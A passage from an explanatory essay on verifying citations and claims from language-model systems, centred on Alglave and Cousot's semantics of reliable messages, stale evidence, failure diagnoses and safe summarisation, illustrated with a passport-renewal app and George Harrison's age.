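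Allen and colleagues expect retrieval to turn gaps into plain verdicts. It could also turn gaps into gluts, especially if the system searches separately for evidence on each side, as they propose. A search for objections will find some for almost any claim. The judge might also still draw on its training. If it were given only source 3 and answered "both", the evidence for 1968 would probably have come from there.

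Judging each source separately would make that mistake easy to spot and would show which sources support the assertion and which count against it. But the assertion about Harrison's age would then get N from every source, so a checker would also need to judge combinations of sources. Judges that read sources also make many errors even on simpler tasks.

Most automatic fact-checkers have no value for "both". *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to having one. Three small language models write arguments for and against a claim, and a fourth model scores each argument. A formula combines the scores into a single strength between 0 and 1, and the system calls the claim true if its strength is at least 0.5. In one version, the claim starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by half the difference in strength between the two sides. Equally strong arguments on both sides therefore leave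 it at 0.5, and so does having no arguments at all. The system calls the claim true in both cases, although a reader can still inspect the arguments.

Datasets for fact-checking commonly use three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. These correspond to T, F and N, so they at least distinguish contradicting evidence from missing evidence. But none of them fits the 1968 release date when sources 2 and 3 are considered together. "Supported" hides source 3, "refuted" hides source 2, and "not enough information" leads the reader to look for more pages when it would be more useful to work out which of the two sources is wrong.

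## When a supported message may be relied on: Alglave and Cousot's semantics

Even after a checker has worked out which source is wrong, its verdict can go out of date. A system that stores "supported" and reads it back a week later may act on a claim whose evidence has since changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 400 scenarios in which new information supersedes something the model learned earlier. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

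An agent can make the mistake even when it has the new information. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory search returned the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. In *When Context Changes* (2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues found that open models sometimes answer with an old value even though the updated one can be recovered from their internal signals.

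Alglave and Cousot's *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) defines when a system may rely on a message. Their semantics covers what the message asserts and whether a source supports it, and also requires the evidence to be current. Their running example is an app that helps a user called Oma renew a passport.

### Three bodies of knowledge

A body of knowledge K consists of facts and rules. Each rule leads from a set of premises to a conclusion, and K justifies whatever the rules derive from the facts. Each claim therefore has a status resembling one of Belnap's four values: + if K derives only the claim, − if it derives only the negation, ± if it derives both and ? if it derives neither. A contradiction doesn't justify unrelated claims here either, because conclusions follow only by the listed rules.

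Alglave and Cousot use three such bodies of knowledge. *Accepted domain knowledge* contains what people in the field currently hold to be true. For Oma, this includes the passport rules in force and the facts about the draft application. *Source-derived knowledge* contains what the system extracts from its sources, such as official web pages and scans, plus what follows from it by the domain rules that the system covers. *Effective knowledge* contains the messages in the system's current context and what follows from them by the system's own rules.

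Accepted knowledge, source-derived knowledge and the context can disagree. An official page may be out of date, the software may misread it, or a message in the context may have no source. In the Harrison example, accepted knowledge contains the two correct dates, source-derived knowledge depends on which of the four sources the system uses, and the context contains the message "He was 25".

### From candidate claims to reliable claims

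Each message m that makes a claim corresponds to one *source item* s, a unit of information as the system stores it. A source item can stand for several claims if the system can't tell them apart. The definitions build on one another:

1. The *candidate claims* of m are all the claims that s could stand for.
2. The *asserted claims* of m are the candidates that the system actually asks a user or another component to rely on.
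3. A candidate claim c is *supported* if c has status + in accepted knowledge, s has status + in source-derived knowledge, and the application lists s as support for c.
4. A claim is *reliable* if m asserts it, it is supported, and m has status + in effective knowledge.

The first two steps serve as an explicature. A "ready" message from the app could mean that the checking program finished without an error, that every required field has been filled in, or that the current draft meets the app's conditions for submission. The developers specify the meaning in a table. In the passport app, the row for "ready" contains only the claim that the current draft passed the readiness checks. It doesn't include Oma's permission to submit the form, so the app may not infer that permission from "ready" and needs a separate message from Oma.

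Readiness has three premises: the picture is acceptable, the form is complete and Oma has confirmed the draft. The first draft meets all three, and the message that it is ready enters the context. Oma then edits the draft. The old message is still in the context, and a faulty rule in the system's effective knowledge lets the system use it to derive that the new draft is ready.

| Body of knowledge | "The old draft is ready" | "The new draft is ready" |
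|---|---|---|
| Effective (context) | + | + |
| Source-derived | + | ? |
| Accepted | + | ? |
| Result | Reliable | Not reliable |

The mistake can't be detected from the context, because the faulty rule is part of what the system works with. The conclusion doesn't meet the third definition, because readiness can't be derived from either source-derived or accepted knowledge. The sources may show that the new picture is acceptable, but nothing shows that the new form is complete or that Oma has confirmed it.

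The definitions apply to each message separately, which suits language models because they can produce different outputs from the same input. In one version of the example, a neural network given the same context can return either "the old draft is ready" or "the new draft is ready". The app keeps the first and blocks the second without anyone having to predict which the network will return.

### When evidence expires

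The claim that the old draft was ready is still true after the edit, so it should not be deleted from the records. But the old checks no longer justify submitting the current draft. *PACMI* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories, similarly distinguishes whether a memory is useful for today's decision from whether it is valid as a historical record.

Alglave and Cousot therefore add conditions for acting on a claim. Before the app marks a draft as ready, a safeguard checks that:

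- every claim in the message is reliable;
- a reliable message exists for every claim that the task requires;
- the evidence cited is current;
- the required authority, such as Oma's confirmation, is on record;
- the action has the effect recorded for it, and the application's policy permits that effect.

Evidence for a claim is current if a logged event records the claim and no later event invalidates it. Suppose the app cites the form check on the old draft as evidence that the new draft is ready. The log contains an edit after that check, so the safeguard rejects the request and can report that the edit made the evidence stale. It could also give other reasons, such as the missing confirmation.

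Checking that the log contains the right kinds of event isn't enough. Alglave and Cousot compare the safeguard with a simpler check that uses only the names and order of events. If the log has no entry for the edit, the simpler check accepts the new draft because the log contains a picture check, a form check and a confirmation, even though all three were for the old draft.

Reasoning over the log cannot reveal an edit that nobody recorded. If the readiness service returns the same observation whether or not Oma has edited the form, a safeguard that receives only that observation must make the same decision in both cases. To be safe, it must reject both requests, including the legitimate one. Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard can accept all and only the acceptable requests only if its observations differ between any two situations that call for opposite decisions. In the example,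 adding a service that observes edits is enough. In general, finding the smallest sufficient set of services is NP-hard.

A web citation can expire in the same way. Suppose a page gave the date as November 1968 when the system fetched it, and its editor has since changed the date. The log correctly records what the page contained, but a reader who opens the link won't find that date. The system can't detect the change unless it fetches the page again.

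### Eight ways to fail

When an asserted claim isn't reliable, the semantics assigns one of eight diagnoses. The diagnosis depends on the statuses of the message, the claim and the source item, and on whether the application lists the item as support. A dash means that the entry doesn't affect the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Message in context | Claim in accepted knowledge | Item in sources | Listed as support? |
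|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | + | + | + | Yes |
| Effective failure | −, ± or ? | – | – | – |
| Refuted assertion | + | − | – | – |
| Unsupported assertion | + | ? | – | – |
| Source–universal mismatch | + | ± | + | – |
| Unsettled source | + | ± | ± or ? | – |
| Refuted source, contradictory claim | + | ± | − | – |
| Source status failure | + | + | −, ± or ? | – |
| Source support gap | + | + | + | No |

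The three diagnoses with ± in the third column arise only when accepted knowledge contradicts itself, which a well-kept set of passport rules should not do. The others matter more for checking citations. In the Harrison example, suppose that accepted knowledge contains the correct dates and that the rules allow a person only one age at a time:

| Message | Sources used | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
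| "He was 25" | 1 and 2 | OK |
| "He was 63" | 1 and 3 | Refuted assertion |
| "He was 25" | 1, 2 and 3 | Source status failure (±) |
| "He was 25" | 4 | Source status failure (?) |

Like Belnap's values, the last two rows distinguish conflicting sources (±) from missing evidence (?).

A source support gap is harder to spot. Suppose a system supports a claim about George Harrison's birth date with a page that gives the birth date of someone it calls only "Harrison". The claim is true and the system has extracted the date correctly, but the developers haven't licensed an item with only a surname as support for a claim about him. This is a source support gap even if the page does describe the right man.

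The label "unsupported assertion" is too broad because it covers both claims that a model invented and claims that it copied faithfully from a page whose content the field has neither accepted nor rejected. An invented claim is a fault in the model, while a copied one may only show that accepted knowledge is incomplete. Someone repairing the system would also need to check the status of the source item, which the definitions include but the label omits.

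A diagnosis of a single moment leaves out how the failure came about, so Alglave and Cousot define further diagnoses that use the log. A source is *stale* if it supported a claim when the claim was accepted and still supports it now that the claim is no longer accepted. For example, a page naming Francis as Pope was stale in May 2025, when ChatGPT gave the broadcasters' journalists his name. An *added hypothesis* is a premise the system used without a reliable message for it, such as an assumption that Oma's old passport is still valid. Diagnosing one requires a record of the premises the system used, which justification terms would provide but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't.

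### What a summary may leave out

An agent can't keep everything in its context, so it compresses information. Alglave and Cousot model one kind of compression, which merges several claims into one stored item. In their example, an app stores two passport scans as the same thumbnail. Suppose the first scan is readable and the second isn't. The claims "scan 1 is readable" and "scan 2 is readable" become one item, and so do their negations. The record then contains both "the scan is readable" and "the scan is not readable", which gives the status ±. The contradiction comes entirely from the storage, because each original claim had a clear status.

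Merging can also produce false conclusions without any contradiction. Suppose one rule makes every picture the camera captures a candidate, and another makes every picture that passes its check usable. If the app stores both "candidate" and "checked" as "picture present", a captured picture meets the second rule's condition and becomes usable without being checked.

A summary doesn't need to keep every distinction, only those that affect the verdicts somebody cares about. Let Q be the set of claims whose verdicts must survive, together with their negations, and let C(H) be everything the rules derive from a set of claims H. Two claims x and y are interchangeable if

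Q ∩ C(H ∪ {x}) = Q ∩ C(H ∪ {y}) for every set H,

and if the same holds for their negations. In words, whatever else the system may know, learning x must lead to the same chosen verdicts as learning y. Alglave and Cousot prove that merging all the interchangeable pairs that the application permits gives the coarsest summary that preserves those verdicts exactly. Any further permitted merge would put at least one of them at risk.

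For example, a summary might shorten both "released in January 1968" and "released in November 1968" to "released in 1968". The two original claims are interchangeable if the only question is whether the album came out in the 1960s, but not if the question is how old Harrison was when it did. Neither claim implies an age by itself, but combined with his birth date, 25 February 1943, the first implies that he was 24 and the second that he was 25.

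This dependence on other knowledge makes the test computationally hard. If every rule has at most one premise, a program only needs to compare what each claim leads to by itself, and it can find the coarsest summary in polynomial time. If rules can have two premises, as in the calculation of an age, the program may have to consider many combinations of other claims. Finding one combination that separates x from y is enough to prove that merging them is unsafe, but proving the merge safe requires showing that no combination separates them. Alglave and Cousot show that deciding whether a single merge is safe is then coNP-complete, even if the rules contain no loops, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and a program can settle small cases like the one above by trying every combination.

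The theorem covers only verdicts chosen in advance. A system that shortened the dates when nobody was asking about ages can't answer a later question about Harrison's age, and agents rarely know what their users will ask later. The theorem also covers only merging, whereas a summary written by a language model leaves things out as well. Omission can change a verdict, because status + requires that the negation can't be derived. If a summary of sources 1, 2 and 3 drops source 3, the item "aged 25" changes from ± to +, and the record no longer shows the dispute.

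### Requiring the claim to be accepted

Unlike the "according to" test and EG-VAR, this semantics rejects a claim that accepted knowledge refutes, even if the sources support it. This suits an app that acts on its conclusions. For example, a passport office will turn down a picture that breaks the current rules, even if the app faithfully followed an old web page.

This semantics requires a body of accepted knowledge to check against. One can imagine writing that down for passport renewal, but for questions on the open web, having it would often mean already having the answer. A checker who knew Harrison's dates for certain, for example, would have little need to ask the chatbot. Accepted knowledge can also be wrong. A correct claim that contradicts it would count as a refuted assertion until the field accepted the claim, whereas the "according to" test would pass it as soon as a source supported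 it.

Alglave and Cousot acknowledge that accepted knowledge is often incomplete or disputed, and they offer a way to bound it. The application supplies a lower bound, K_lo, which certainly contains only accepted knowledge, and an upper bound, K_hi, which certainly contains all of it. A claim passes if it can be derived from K_lo and its negation cannot be derived from K_hi. It then has status + in every body of knowledge between the two bounds.

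For Harrison, K_lo might contain dates that somebody has verified, and K_hi every date that might still turn out to be right. If K_hi includes July 2006, then 63 follows from it, and therefore "not 25", so the claim doesn't pass. This result is cautious and doesn't show that the claim is false. To get a positive verdict, somebody must first rule out source 3, a decision that the builders of the evidence models also had to make.

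### Who supplies the meanings

The semantics calculates verdicts from inputs that the application must supply: the meaning of each message, the claims it asserts, the facts extracted from the sources, the list of what supports what, and the events that invalidate earlier evidence. The application must therefore interpret any prose before the definitions apply, and interpreting prose caused most of the trouble for the AIS raters and the automatic judges. EG-VAR has the same limit.

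Alglave and Cousot chose this division deliberately. They argue that no general definition could settle the meaning of ordinary language, because in many fields it is unclear, disputed or changing, so they assign the task to developers and specialists in meaning who know the application. In their view, formal definitions are still worth pursuing despite these limits, which "mark where the obligations sit." If a page is outdated, the fault lies in the choice of sources, whereas if the software misread the page, the fault lies in the extraction. This division helps assign blame, but it leaves most of the work of checking a citation to others.

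For a passport app with a few dozen message types, people can write the tables by hand. An assistant that answers questions about anything would need automatic methods, and each has known errors:

| Input | Method that could supply it | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| What a message asserts | Claim extraction, such as Claimify | Missed 6.1% of the sentences that contained a claim |
| What supports what | A judge model, such as TRUE | Misjudged nearly a third of claims from AI search engines |
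| Facts from the sources | A language model that extracts them | Took in corrupted records |
| What has gone out of date | A language model that compares old and new information | The best model in *STALE* scored 55.2% |

The evidence on extraction comes from a pilot in *When Does Memory Help?*. When some of the stored records were stale, the agent's performance fell by 0.20 with a language model as the extractor and by at most 0.05 with fixed text patterns, which rejected the corrupted records. The 0.20 drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TRUE is an old judge, and newer ones do better on many tasks.

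Errors accumulate because a claim is reliable only if every condition holds. If each of the four inputs were right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would be right for only 66% of claims (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Some errors would be less harmful than others. A judge that wrongly lists a page as support for a true claim sends the reader to a useless page. If the claim is false, it still has to pass a check against accepted knowledge, but that protection disappears if the same language model also supplies the accepted knowledge, because it may repeat its mistake there.

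Better records would reduce the guesswork about what is out of date. *PACMI* stores memories and new evidence in a graph of dependencies, so that when new evidence replaces one memory, the system can also mark the memories that depend on that memory. Its benchmark is deliberately artificial, with one new piece of evidence and six earlier memories per case. Wang and colleagues propose including "candidate" links in such graphs, to record that content flowed from a document to a claim even if nobody has confirmed that the document supports the claim. Treating a candidate link as support would repeat the mistake of accepting any page that contains the right words.

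Alglave and Cousot built a program that applies their checks, but they haven't tested it with a live language model. In one trial, they asked it to export two passport forms as PDFs, one confirmed and one edited after confirmation. The program exported the first and blocked the second, although both passed the checks on permissions and the order of events. Two of the remaining checks failed for the edited form, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stale evidence.

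Another trial used three valid and five invalid requests. The checks on permissions and on agreement with the service's records let through four of the invalid ones, while the full set of checks let through none. Removing any one of the five safeguard conditions made no difference, because the others still caught every invalid request. With only eight requests, all written by the researchers, the trial can't show how often the program would fail in use.

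They also encoded the passport example for an automatic solver, which confirmed 110 of its facts, verdicts and reasons. When they deleted the one entry recording that Oma's edit invalidates the earlier form check, exactly three judgments failed, all of which depended on that entry. The new draft would still have failed other checks, such as the one for Oma's confirmation, but the program would no longer have treated the old form check as out of date.
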